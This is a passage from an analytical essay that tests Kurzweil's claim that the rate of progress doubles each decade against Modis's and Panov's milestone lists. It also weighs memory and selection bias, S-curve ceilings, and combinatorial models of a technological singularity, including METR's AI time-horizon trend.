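Kurzweil does extend the rule that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every ten years. He uses "paradigm shift" to mean a change in the fundamental approach to a technical problem, like the move from vacuum tubes to transistors. He concludes from this rule that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of progress in 2000.

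The sum is simple. If progress runs at twice the rate of 2000 throughout the first decade, four times in the second and 1,024 times in the tenth, the total is

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

This calculation slightly overcounts because it applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade. With smooth growth, the total is (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years. Kurzweil says "on the order of" 20,000, so the difference hardly matters.

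The same decade-by-decade count gives several of Kurzweil's other figures, at least approximately. Long Now's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a summary of a talk he gave in the month of Drum's post, predicts 10,000 years of change in the next 90 years and 20,000 in the next 100. The count gives 10,220 and 20,460. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expects a century of progress in 25 years. The count gives the same result, with 20 years' worth in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the next five years. Extended backwards, the count makes the twentieth century's progress equal to about 20 years at the rate of 2000, which is the figure in his 2005 book. His essay for the website Edge, *The Singularity*, gives 25 years for the same century.

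The arithmetic is therefore sound, but the rule is doubtful. A quantity that doubles every decade grows by about 7 per cent a year, and each decade adds as much as all the time before it. In Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?*, the computer scientist Edward Felten concludes that, by this rule, humanity would have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as between 1,000,000 BC and 1992. He thinks that can't be right under any reasonable definition of progress.

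Kurzweil answers the part of the objection about the distant past by saying that the rate of progress is doubling every decade "right now" and that doublings used to take longer. If so, the earlier total would be larger than Felten assumes. But the objection still holds for the twentieth century, where Kurzweil's figure of 20 years matches a doubling every decade. By that count, the 1990s account for ten of the 20 years, as much progress as the previous nine decades together. Those nine decades include the aeroplane, antibiotics, nuclear energy, the transistor and the discovery of the structure of DNA.

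The claim is less absurd if "progress" means something like the number of calculations that computers perform. When a quantity doubles at regular intervals, the latest interval does count for more than all the earlier ones combined. Felten takes progress to mean the advance of human knowledge, understanding or well-being, which Kurzweil never measures. Modis faces the same difficulty. On his fitted curve, each milestone brings 2.11 times as much change as the one before, so the internet and the human genome bring slightly more than the previous 27 milestones combined, including the origin of life.

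Kurzweil's rule also leads back to a milestone every few days, only later. Suppose that milestones were arriving once a decade in 2000 and that their rate doubles every ten years:

| Year | Interval between milestones |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 10 years |
| 2026 | 20 months |
| 2045 | 5 months |
| 2090 | 7 days |
| 2100 | 3.6 days |

The starting point makes little difference, because doubling the first interval delays every later date by only a decade. If milestones were 45 years apart in 2000, like the last two on Modis's list, they would become weekly in about 2112. On a hyperbola, the weekly pace lasts only about two weeks before the formula breaks down, whereas on this exponential the pace keeps rising. Kurzweil's reply to Drum therefore postpones the strange result by most of a century but makes it last longer.

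Kurzweil could avoid this implication by saying that a paradigm shift is smaller than a milestone. A thousand changes of technical approach in ten years are easier to imagine than a thousand events like the invention of farming. But when he introduces his chart, he labels the vertical axis "paradigm-shift time", and the chart's points include farming, writing and the first mammals. If the term covers those events in the past and much smaller ones in the future, the doubling rule no longer extends the trend on the chart.

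Some readers have mistakenly turned the rule into a hyperbola. Kurzweil writes that the world will make another 20 years of progress in fourteen years, "and then do the same again in only seven years". The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, continues the series as 14, 7, 3.5 and so on. After fifteen steps and some 27 years, a whole twentieth century of change takes eight hours. The infinite series adds up to 28 years, which implies a singularity in 2028. Doubling the rate of progress every decade gives a different series. Successive blocks of 20 years' progress take about 12.5 years, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4, and the fifteenth takes eleven months and ends in 2044. The mistake is easy to make because the first two steps look like halving, but the total time grows without limit as blocks are added, so this series implies no singularity date.

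### Is the singularity always near?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly used Drum's extended chart to make a more general objection. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he calls the singularity a mirage that moves with the observer. He argues that such a chart will appear to show a singularity happening "now" whenever it is drawn, so people would also have found one at the time of the first cities, in 1800, or when radio was invented.

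For exponential growth, Kelly is right, for the same reason that the curve has no fixed "knee". If a rate doubles every ten years, moving forward by s years simply multiplies the whole curve by a constant:

2^((t + s)/10) = 2^(s/10) × 2^(t/10)

An exponential curve looks the same after it is extended and its vertical scale is redrawn to fit, so its shape doesn't make any date special. Kelly shows this with a series of images by Philip Winston, in which the steep end of the curve flattens each time Winston extends it by ten years.

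A date can still be special because of something outside the curve. Kurzweil tells a story about lily pads that double in number every few days. They cover less than one per cent of a lake when its owner goes on holiday, and the whole lake when he returns. Their growth curve has no special point, but the lake has a fixed size, so it fills on a definite day. Kurzweil thinks of his singularity similarly, as a time when growth is still finite but change becomes too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. Kelly's argument about the shape of the curve doesn't refute this, but it means Kurzweil has to defend the threshold separately, because a steep-looking graph can't establish it.

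Kelly is wrong to extend the point to every log-log chart. Steady progress would not look like a singularity on Kurzweil's axes, because milestones exactly a century apart would form a horizontal line. If progress accelerated exponentially, the points would level off at the current interval. They fall in a straight line toward zero at the present only if they follow a hyperbola whose singularity date is the present.

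Modis's list gives a way to test what Franklin would have found. Each interval, multiplied by Korotayev's constant of 2.054, gives its own estimate of t*. The last column shows how far that estimate would move if the interval were 10 per cent longer:

| Start of interval | Length | Implied t* | Shift from a 10 per cent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2907 BCE | 2,470 years | 2166 | 507 years |
| 437 BCE | 997 years | 1611 | 205 years |
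| 560 CE | 901 years | 2411 | 185 years |
| 1461 | 316 years | 2110 | 65 years |
| 1777 | 123 years | 2030 | 25 years |
| 1900 | 50 years | 2003 | 10 years |
| 1950 | 45 years | 2042 | 9 years |

In 1800 only the first four intervals were complete. With this list and Korotayev's constant, Franklin would have had estimates of 2166, 1611, 2411 and 2110 for the singularity. Their average is about 2075, nearly three centuries ahead, so he would not have concluded that the singularity was happening in his own time. The singularity date of a hyperbola fitted to a fixed list does not depend on when someone draws the chart.

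Kelly's mirage is a real risk with this method. Any single interval, whatever its length, gives a singularity date slightly more than one further interval after it ends. If milestones always came once a century, each new interval would again put the singularity about a century ahead. A fixed date is credible only if the estimates stay roughly the same as time passes. The interval that starts in 1950 begins 173 years after the one that starts in 1777, but its estimate is only twelve years later. If we add AI as a milestone of 2023, as Modis's latest list does, the 28 years after 1995 imply a date of about 2053. The estimate has moved again, but by much less than the 45 years between 1950 and 1995. The evidence from this list therefore favours a fairly stable date over Kelly's mirage.

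But that date depends on the last three or four intervals, where one decision about what counts as a milestone can move the result by a century. Panov's list has no milestone in 1900. Without the 1900 milestone, Modis's list would have a 173-year interval from 1777 to 1950, which implies a singularity in 2132. If we keep 1900 and add the microprocessor in 1971, the 21-year interval from 1950 to 1971 implies a singularity in 1993.

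## Whether memory and selection create the acceleration

The singularity dates near 2029 come from lists that people compiled around 2000, and so do the estimates for an observer in 1800. That observer would have needed a modern list to calculate those dates, and a list made in 1800 might have looked very different. If people in every age choose many events from their own time and few from the distant past, history will seem to each generation to speed up towards its own day, even if it doesn't.

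### Schmidhuber's series and his doubts about it

In 2006 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, published an accelerating series together with a reason to distrust it. He counts back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years and finds that the main chapters of history books halve their distance from that date at each step:

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Main events |
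|---|---|---|
| 512 | about 39,000 BCE | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | about 18,400 BCE | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | about 8200 BCE | Farming |
| 64 | about 3100 BCE | Writing, first high civilizations |
| 32 | about 520 BCE | Greek democracy and science, Asian religions |
| 16 | 760 CE | Printing in China, Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | Renaissance, European printing, guns |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, steam engines |
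| 2 | 1880 | Electricity, combustion engines, modern medicine |
| 1 | 1960 | Computers, spacecraft, DNA |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |

The next entries fall in 2020 and 2030, and infinitely many more follow before 2040. Schmidhuber puts the error in each date at not much more than 10 per cent. A shorter series from the history of computing starts with a mechanical calculator in 1623, reaches the Web in 1990, and converges between 2030 and 2040.

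The fit depends on very broad entries, and a regular series is not hard to find when one entry can cover events several centuries apart. The entry for 1400 also includes the Reformation, which began in 1517. That is 523 years before 2040 instead of 640, an error of 18 per cent. Schmidhuber puts the Indian invention of zero in the entry for 520 BCE, while Modis puts it in his cluster for 560 CE, more than a thousand years later.

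Schmidhuber says he may have picked out patterns that suit his wishes, since he was born in 1963, would like to witness the convergence, and can't expect to live long past 2040. He also imagines a historian in 1525 who looks back on European printing in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. By the same halving rule, history would have converged in about 1540. Schmidhuber argues that Kurzweil's collection of lists doesn't protect against this error, because all the historians in it are contemporary.

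He suggests that people and history books may give equal space to stretches of the past that get longer the further back they go. The period between four and eight lifetimes ago would get about as much space as the period between two and four. Only a few events from the older period would be remembered, so remembered events would always seem to come faster toward the present.

Modis raises the same possibility in an "afterthought" to his 2012 chapter. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet. He wonders whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now will know what Facebook, or even the internet, was. He writes that the fading of older events from collective memory "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones", in which case the apparent singularity would have nothing to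 do with 2045 or any other year.

### From fading memory to a hyperbola

Suppose that great events have always happened at the same steady rate, and that someone compiles a list at date T. An event at date t then has the age T − t. If the number of events per year that make the list falls in proportion to 1/age, the rate on the list is

C/(T − t)

This is the hyperbola Korotayev fitted, with the date of compilation in place of t*. The list contains the same number of events, C × ln 2, between any age and twice that age, which is Schmidhuber's rule of equal space.

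The table shows two invented lists, purely as an illustration. One list-maker works in 2000 and the other in 1900, and both choose events that are 5, 10, 20, 40 years old and so on:

| Age of event | Years to the next | Events per year | Date on the list of 2000 | Date on the list of 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | – | 1995 | 1895 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 | 1990 | 1890 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.1 | 1980 | 1880 |
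| 40 | 20 | 0.05 | 1960 | 1860 |
| 80 | 40 | 0.025 | 1920 | 1820 |
| 160 | 80 | 0.0125 | 1840 | 1740 |
| 320 | 160 | 0.006 | 1680 | 1580 |
| 640 | 320 | 0.003 | 1360 | 1260 |

In every row the rate is exactly 2 divided by the age, and this constant is almost the same as Korotayev's 2.054 and 1.886. Yet the same table could come from a world that had one such event every year since the beginning of time. The first list, with its singularity in 2000, includes only one event from the nineteenth century, while the second, with its singularity in 1900, includes five.

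This pattern can arise even if list-makers forget nothing. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post, derives it from the layout of a timeline. To fit both billions of years and the last few decades on one page, people will probably use a logarithmic scale, which puts equal distances between the marks for 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago. If events are spread evenly along that scale, the ratio between the ages of successive events is constant, which again gives a hyperbola.

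A rising standard for older events has the same effect. Suppose the chance of an event of size s or larger in any year is 1/s, so events ten times as large are ten times as rare. If the size needed to get on the list grows in proportion to an event's age, the number of qualifying events per year falls as 1/age. Facebook was eight years old when Modis wrote about it, so it would have had to meet a much lower standard than the steam engine.

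If memory and selection create the acceleration, then on the simplest version of this explanation the singularity date should equal the date of the list. Panov's analysis gave 2004, and he first presented it in November 2003. Korotayev's dates of 2027 and 2029 are about a quarter of a century later than the lists, which seems to count against the explanation. But list-makers may hesitate to include very recent events. Schmidhuber (2007) remarks in *2006*, a survey of AI's past and future, that the significance of an event is harder to judge the more recent it is. Rubin, Rahhal and Poon (1998) also report, in *Things learned in early adulthood are remembered best*, that older adults think the most important world events happened when they themselves were about 10 to 30. Both tendencies would leave fewer events in the last few decades of a list, which would lengthen its final intervals and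 push the fitted date past the date of compilation.

### How attention to the past declines

Pollmann (1998), in *On forgetting the historical past*, found some direct evidence for the 1/age rule by counting how often newspapers mention particular years. Three newspapers, one each in German, Dutch and English, supplied almost 160,000 mentions of years between 1200 and 1993, nearly all from issues of 1994. The number of mentions was inversely proportional to the year's age. An inverse curve fitted better than the ten other standard curves Pollmann tried, and it accounted for about 96 per cent of the variation in ten-year averages. Shorter counts from *Le Monde*, *El Mundo* and *The Times* gave the same shape, although years such as 1945 were mentioned more often than expected from the curve.

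Pollmann also counted mentions of future years, from 1996 to 2030, and they fell off with distance from the present in the same way. A real increase in newsworthy events could partly explain the counts for past years, but it can't explain this decline, because the future years hadn't happened yet. He concludes that the curves measure how much attention people pay to a time, which depends on its distance from the present, rather than how much they know about it.

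Mentioning a year in a newspaper is very different from ranking it among the turning points of the universe, and Pollmann's data cover only eight centuries. Other researchers have found that memory fades along different curves. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022), which analyses Wikipedia page views over days, lists earlier models in which collective memory fades as a power of time, exponentially or as a "stretched" exponential. If events happened at a steady rate and memory of them faded exponentially, the number of remembered events per year would rise exponentially towards the present, not hyperbolically. Schmidhuber mentions a second rule, in which everything older than n years together gets a share of memory proportional to 1/n. Taken literally, that rule makes the number of events per year fall with the square of their age. Korotayev's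 exponents, 1.003 and 1.01, fit the rule of equal space for each doubling of age much better.

### What two independent lists can show

Korotayev takes the near-identical curves from Modis's and Panov's independent lists as a sign of a real regularity. The agreement does rule out one man's taste, a mistake in one set of books, and Modis's method of grouping events into bars as the source of both curves.

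The agreement between the two lists doesn't rule out a bias that both men shared. They finished their lists within a few years of each other, and both wrote for readers who wanted to know how the world came to be as it is now. Pollmann's newspapers, in five languages, were also independent of one another, and their curves still agreed. Independent observers can share the same distortion when they look back from the same point in time.

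The fit of 99.9 per cent is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each interval is the age of one event minus the age of the next, so the two quantities in the fit come from the same dates. An event 10,000 years old can't have more than 10,000 years between it and the next one, and the interval is shorter than 1,000 years only if the next event is more than 9,000 years old. Most intervals therefore lie between a tenth of the event's age and the whole of it, while the ages run from a few years to ten billion. On a log-log plot covering that range, almost any list with entries in every period will lie close to a straight line.

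By a rough calculation, if 27 dates fall at random along a logarithmic timeline from five years ago to ten billion years ago, a straight line through the logarithms of age and interval accounts on average for about 97 per cent of the variation. The two real lists are more regular than that, but an editor who avoids both long gaps and crowded periods would also produce regular spacing, and so would Modis's rule of one cluster per bar. The *Special Present fallacy* post found that a straight line accounts for only 70 per cent of the variation in Modis's data on ordinary axes, where the largest intervals dominate. Modis warns in the same 2012 chapter that a high correlation does not make a good fit, though he is criticising Kurzweil's chart of the American economy.

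The similar constants are not surprising either, because any factor a between 1.9 and 2.5 in the formula C = a/(a − 1) gives a constant between 1.7 and 2.1.

### How much of the acceleration could be real

A list shows the product of two things:

rate on the list = true rate of events × share that the list-maker includes

The list alone doesn't show how much of the acceleration is real and how much comes from memory and selection. If the share of events that make the list falls as 1/age, the true rate has been steady. If the share is the same for every period, the whole acceleration is real. In an intermediate case, where the share falls as 1/√age, a list with events a hundred times as frequent a century ago as 10,000 years ago would reflect only a tenfold true increase.

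At least part of the acceleration in human history is real. If the rate of change had been perfectly steady over billions of years, the ten thousand years before farming would have contained as many changes on the scale of writing, printing and antibiotics as the ten thousand years since, which is hard to believe. The evidence for slow early change also doesn't depend on collective memory. Archaeologists use excavated evidence to work out how long people kept making the same hand axes, and our knowledge of the first complex cells doesn't come from memory either.

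But selection can also distort the part of the list that covers events nobody remembers. Three of Modis's milestones between 30 million and 5 million years ago concern the ancestors and relatives of humans: the first hominids, the first orangutan, and the split between humans and chimpanzees. The lineages of whales and grasses also branched, but none of those branchings is on the list. As the list approaches the present, its subject narrows from all life to apes, then to humans, and finally to societies with writing and advanced technology, which makes finer divisions seem worth recording.

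### Many events under one name

The *Special Present fallacy* post points out that someone living in 1600 would have listed as many momentous events from the previous century as we list from the twentieth. Someone making a list today would probably group all those earlier events under "the Reformation" but list radio, flight, nuclear weapons, transistors and the internet separately.

Modis's list does much the same. It combines printing, the discovery of the New World and the scientific method into one milestone, dated 1461, and the next comes 316 years later. If we count printing and Columbus separately, using Schmidhuber's dates, they are 48 years apart. The transistor and the internet are 45 years apart, so on this count milestones were already coming about as fast before 1500 as in the twentieth century.

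We can also merge the recent events. A historian in the year 3000 might treat modern physics, the transistor and the internet as one electrical and electronic revolution, with an average date of 1948. On Modis's list, the interval that begins in 1950 is one-seventh as long as the one that begins in 1461. After the merger, the last interval would run from 1777 to 1948, and its 171 years would be more than half the length of the one that begins in 1461.

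Even if Modis based his milestones on how events bunched together on his chart rather than on his own judgment, what counts as a bunch depends on the width of the bars, and his bars are wider for older periods. His milestone at 430 million years ago includes both the Cambrian explosion and the first reptiles, which are some 200 million years apart.

There is no neutral rule for dividing history into events. The industrial revolution is one event in a history of the world and hundreds in a history of Manchester. A list can support a claim about pace only if its maker uses the same level of detail throughout, which the equal-importance assumption presupposes.

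### A fair test

Comparing lists of events from different centuries would help to distinguish the effect of memory from real change. Researchers could take universal histories or encyclopedias from 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2000, extract the same number of leading events from each by the same rule, and fit a hyperbola to each list. The singularity date should move forward by about a century from one list to the next if forgetting creates the curve, but stay the same if the acceleration is real. The lists would have to start with the invention of writing, because nobody in 1700 knew about the early history of life.

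The Psychonomic Society's *Teddy Who?* describes a test of this kind with American presidents. Students recalled the early presidents and the most recent ones well, and the forgetting curve had the same shape each time researchers ran the test. But fewer students recalled each recent president as time passed. Every student remembered Richard Nixon in 1974, about 60 per cent did in 1991, and 25 per cent did in 2009.

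Older lists of inventions give a hint of what the historical version might find. In 1898 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace counted thirteen inventions of the first rank in the nineteenth century and only seven in all earlier history. The newspaper item *Inventions of the Century* reprints his choices. They include railways, the telephone and anaesthetics, but also lucifer matches, gas lighting and the phonograph, and the discoveries listed after them include "the uses of dust". Modis's list has only one milestone between 1777 and 1950. Much of this difference comes from Wallace's lower standard, and he was writing a book in praise of his own century. Even so, he could have used his list in 1898 to draw a steep chart of accelerating progress, though few people today would include matches on such a chart.

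Another approach avoids lists and measures something that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of importance. World population and economic output are the usual choices, because researchers can estimate them by the same definition for every period, although the early figures are rough. Modis also plots the number of transistors on Intel's processors, and an engineer counting those on the same chip in 2100 would get the same number as today. But none of these quantities measures how often milestones occur, so a rise in one can show that something real accelerated without showing that events like the invention of writing are coming closer together.

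## Why the curve should bend before it gets there

Even if all the acceleration on the lists is real, the fitted hyperbola must stop describing the world before its singularity date, because infinitely many milestones can't happen in a finite time. We don't know how frequent they would become before then. The last complete interval on Modis's 2012 list is 45 years long, so the rate would have to rise about 2,300 times to reach one milestone a week. The rate could level off before that while progress continued. If it levelled off after rising a hundredfold, milestones would come about every five months, which would be astonishing but still far slower than the extrapolation.

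Four things might slow the acceleration. The supply of possible change may run out, change may happen in separate steps, events take time to have an effect, and people may decide to slow down.

### Why early data can't show the ceiling

The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, as shown earlier, and it also gives almost no clue to the height of the ceiling. The curve's equation shows why:

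dX/dt = aX × (1 − X/M)

Here X is the amount of growth so far, a is the initial growth rate and M is the ceiling. The ceiling appears only in the bracket, which equals 0.99 when X is at 1 per cent of the ceiling and 0.5 at the halfway point, so at first the ceiling has almost no effect. The table compares an exponential with two logistic curves whose ceilings differ tenfold, with a = 0.1 for all three:

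| Time | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 40 | 52 | 54 | 55 |
| 60 | 287 | 388 | 403 |
| 80 | 749 | 2,296 | 2,981 |
| 100 | 957 | 6,878 | 22,026 |

At time 40 the two logistic curves are only 5 per cent apart, which is well within the uncertainty of most milestone dates.

The logistic is only the simplest S-curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes others that stay exactly exponential until they reach half of their ceiling. Even perfect data from before that point would not show how high the ceiling is.

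A hyperbola can bend in the same way. LePoire's *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* combines the two kinds of growth in the equation y′ = k[y(1 − y)]², where y is the fraction of the ceiling reached and y′ is its speed of growth. When y is small, this is almost y′ = ky², which produces a hyperbola. At 1 per cent of the ceiling the curve grows 98 per cent as fast as the hyperbola would, and at 50 per cent it grows only a quarter as fast. Growth could therefore still slow later, even though a hyperbola fits past milestones well.

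### Modis's logistic forecast

Modis thinks the slowdown has begun. He fitted the change per milestone with a bell-shaped curve, which shows how fast a logistic grows at each point. The exponential fit to the same data puts milestones 29 to 33 between 2009 and 2021. The logistic fit gives very different dates, though Modis has since updated them:

| Milestone | Date | Years since the previous milestone |
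|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 38 |
| 30 | 2078 | 45 |
| 31 | 2146 | 68 |
| 32 | 2270 | 124 |
| 33 | 2515 | 245 |

On this curve, the pace of change peaks in the mid-1990s, and people born in the 1940s live through more milestones than anyone before or after them.

Modis prefers the logistic partly because it fits slightly better and because the last known point lies below the exponential. He calls these weak arguments and gives more weight to the forecasts. The exponential predicted a milestone in 2009, but in 2012 he could see no obvious candidate, whereas the importance of the internet was clear while it was still spreading. A missing milestone in 2009 is evidence against the exponential, but it doesn't favour the logistic over other slower patterns. For example, if milestones kept arriving every 45 years, the next would come in 2040.

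Modis also argues that natural growth generally follows S-curves, with ceilings not far above the level at which growth starts to look explosive. In three cases (American oil production, transistors on a chip and world population), he estimates that the ceiling was at most 14 times that level. If the milestone rate rose 14-fold, there would be a milestone about every three years. But he had to judge by eye where each explosion began, and for transistors he chose the date of the ceiling in advance.

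The position of the peak is another reason for doubt. Sandberg and colleagues find that S-curves fitted to incomplete data tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Modis's fit does both. It puts the inflection point in the mid-1990s, close to his last milestone in 1995, and the ceiling of a logistic curve is always twice its level at the inflection point. He also infers from the curve's symmetry that the universe has about another 15 billion years left, but nothing in his list of milestones independently supports that number.

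Forecasters have often expected a rising trend to bend sooner than it did. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of "peak oil", the date at which world production starts to fall. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that it would come between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production rose. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* adds the example of solar power, where official forecasters predicted year after year that growth would level off.

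A recent example is the "time horizon" of AI systems, which the research organisation METR measures. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the system completes half the time. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to records that ended in November 2025 and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. They presented this as a sign that exponential forecasts are fragile, and did not claim that their own forecast was reliable. According to Astral Codex Ten, the next model released did not follow their curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the rise as still exponential when METR's series ends in May 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's doubling times as 196 days for 2019 to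 2025 and 131 days since 2023, which means that growth sped up.

These failures show that a curve fitted before the bend is poor evidence of when the bend will come, not that growth has no ceiling. Milestones could come weekly only if the ceiling were more than 2,000 times the present rate, and the dates on the list are not enough to tell whether it is that high.

### When one S-curve replaces another

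Kurzweil accepts that every technology follows an S-curve. In his 2001 essay he expects the shrinking of transistors on flat chips to reach its limit by 2019. But he argues that a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limit, so overall growth continues. Computing had already passed from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his figures, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He grants that matter and energy set a final limit but expects it to become an issue only in "a couple of centuries".

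Ge and colleagues prove that if several S-curves multiply one another and reach their inflection points at different times, their product grows roughly exponentially at first, then more slowly each time one of them levels off, and flattens after the last. So the argument needs new S-curves to keep arriving, and the past doesn't guarantee that they will. Astral Codex Ten gives the air speed record as a case where they stopped. Propellers gave way to faster jets, but the record has stayed at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody has had enough reason to pay for the next step.

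Modis replies that a chain of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve. He cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries, and the growth of Italian railways, which came in three waves. In his model, the smaller S-curves last longest in the middle of the chain, when overall growth is fastest, and become shorter as the potential for growth runs out. If a worker loading computers onto lorries notices that the model names change three times as often as they used to, the worker could infer that the technology has used up about 87 per cent of its potential.

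This rule conflicts with Modis's own curve for the milestones. Steps in the chain get longer while overall growth speeds up, but the intervals between milestones got shorter during that phase. If the milestones were steps in such a chain, their shrinking intervals would mean that overall growth was nearly finished long before the 1990s, where Modis puts the midpoint.

His forecasts from this approach have also done badly. He estimated from the shortening gaps between versions of Microsoft Windows that the technology would be between 69 and 80 per cent exhausted by 2012. But the gap between Windows 10 in 2015 and Windows 11 in 2021 was longer than any on his chart.

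The forecast for the internet failed more clearly. In 2012 Modis repeated his 2005 finding that the share of people online had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72 per cent, and would not rise much above 67 per cent in the European Union. Elsewhere it would rise from 18 to 33 per cent in ten years. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, estimates that 76 per cent of the world's population is now online. The share in high-income countries is 93 per cent, according to *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (Wang, 2026), a news report on the same figures.

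Modis had partly hedged by writing that Africa, China and India would eventually have far more users, and that a new S-curve could start after about a decade of slow growth. But in doing so he conceded much of Kurzweil's case. If another S-curve can follow whenever a ceiling turns out to be too low, we can't tell from finding a ceiling when the whole process will stop.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that a trend nobody understands should be expected to last about as long again as it already has. By that rule, the trend in AI progress since 2019 would continue for roughly seven more years. The rule gives no sensible answer for milestones, because the result depends on the unit. The acceleration should continue for billions more years if we count in years, which the hyperbola makes impossible. If we count in milestones instead, it should continue for about 28 more, and the exponential fit places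 those within the 26 years after 1995.

### Combinations and separate steps

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, propose a mechanism that would produce the hyperbola. They assume that new things arise when old ones combine. Three things allow seven combinations: each one alone, three pairs and one triple. Ten things allow 1,023, and every further thing roughly doubles the number. Larger combinations are harder to achieve, so the model gives a combination of i things a weight of αⁱ, where α lies between 0 and 1. If M things exist already, the weights of all possible combinations add up to

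(1 + α)^M − 1

New things appear at a rate proportional to this sum. Once M is large, each new thing multiplies the rate by 1 + α.

If time runs continuously, the milestone rate r then follows

dr/dt = βr², with β = ln(1 + α)

and the solution is r = (1/β)/(t* − t). This is the hyperbola C/(t* − t), with C equal to 1/β. For Modis's list, Bellina and colleagues find α = 0.67 and β = 0.513. That makes C about 1.95, close to Korotayev's 2.054.

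So the model gives a reason why past milestones might speed up later ones, but the reason is fairly abstract. The model treats flowering plants, democracy and the steam engine as parts that can all combine with one another. Bellina and colleagues allow every combination because they know of no specific mechanism behind these events.

Their objection to the singularity concerns the assumption of continuous time. In their original model time moves in steps, and the things that exist at the start of a step determine how many new ones appear during it. The rate after each step is

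new rate = old rate + β × (old rate)² × length of step

Every date lies a finite number of steps ahead, and each step adds a finite amount, so the rate never becomes infinite. The table shows an invented case with β = 0.5, steps of 25 years and a starting rate of one milestone every 50 years:

| Years from the start | Milestones per year, continuous time | Milestones per year, 25-year steps |
|---|---|---|
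| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 75 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 100 | infinite | 0.07 |
| 150 | – | 0.38 |
| 175 | – | 2.2 |
| 200 | – | 64 |

The steps remove the infinity but don't prevent weekly milestones. In this example, the rate passes one a week by year 200 and reaches about 140 a day after one more step. Unlike on the continuous curve, this pace never ends. With one-year steps instead of 25-year steps, weekly milestones would arrive only a few years after the continuous curve becomes infinite.

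Bellina and colleagues forecast the next milestones, in 2045 and 2065, using a different kind of step, which lasts from one milestone to the next. This version also has a singularity, in 2103, because each step is 1.513 times shorter than the one before. The intervals run 45, 30, 20 and 13 years and so on, and add up to 133 years. Bellina and colleagues take the 2065 date as evidence that the singularity doesn't apply to the step-by-step model, because their continuous curve becomes infinite earlier, in about 2058. But a step-by-step model avoids a singularity only if its steps can't keep shrinking.

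The forecast dates are also twenty years too late. Modis counted his milestones back from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues count the same numbers back from 2020, which moves the internet from 1995 to 2015. With the original dates, the next milestones would fall in 2025 and 2045, and the intervals would reach zero in 2083.

Bellina and colleagues put little weight on these dates. They call the forecast for 2065 purely speculative, and their singularity date for Modis's list is uncertain by 18 years either way. For Panov's list they get 2016, which had already passed. They conclude that the fitted date is almost no help in predicting when growth will slow, because the model contains no limits such as scarce resources. That seems right, and it applies to reassuring forecasts as well as alarming ones.

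The most useful evidence in their paper comes from American patents, which officials classify by the technologies they use. The number of patents rises exponentially with the number of technology codes, as the combinatorial model implies. But the number of codes rose linearly until 1980, so patents grew exponentially over time, not hyperbolically. By 2020 there was only about one new code for every 821 patents. Combination therefore leads to hyperbolic growth only if each new thing becomes an ingredient for later ones, and most patented inventions apparently don't open a new technology.

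### The time an event needs to take effect

A minimum length for each step would need a physical or social cause. The most plausible is that an invention changes the world only after people have built it, adopted it and adjusted to it. According to LePoire, Panov similarly argues that evolution can't approach an infinite rate because it needs resources and because new technologies and cultures have to prove themselves in their environment.

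Modis dates the internet milestone to 1995. According to the ITU, the share of people online was still rising in 2026, from 74 to 76 per cent in a year, and 2 billion people were still offline. If milestones had come every six days since 1995, nearly 1,900 more would have followed the internet by 2026. Newer technology also spreads unevenly. Wang reports that 5G mobile networks cover 59 per cent of the world's population, but 86 per cent in high-income countries and 4 per cent in low-income ones.

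Many inventions can spread at the same time, as radio, cars and aircraft did in the early twentieth century, so slow adoption doesn't force one event to wait for another. But people who compile lists of milestones tend to group such events under one name, as Modis did with these. If machines made ten discoveries in one year, each as important as the steam engine, later historians might well record them as a single revolution.

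This argument makes weekly milestones very unlikely, but it limits how many milestones get listed much more than how much the world changes. A world with one milestone per decade could still be changing far faster than ours.

Kurzweil replies that adoption itself will speed up. His example is a speech recognition program that his company trained for years and anyone could then download in seconds. People who learn French can't copy the skill into someone else's head, but they can copy a trained program to billions of computers. He also imagines scientists with artificial brains who think a thousand or a million times faster than people. Forty-five years of work would take them about 16 days at the lower speed and 24 minutes at the higher.

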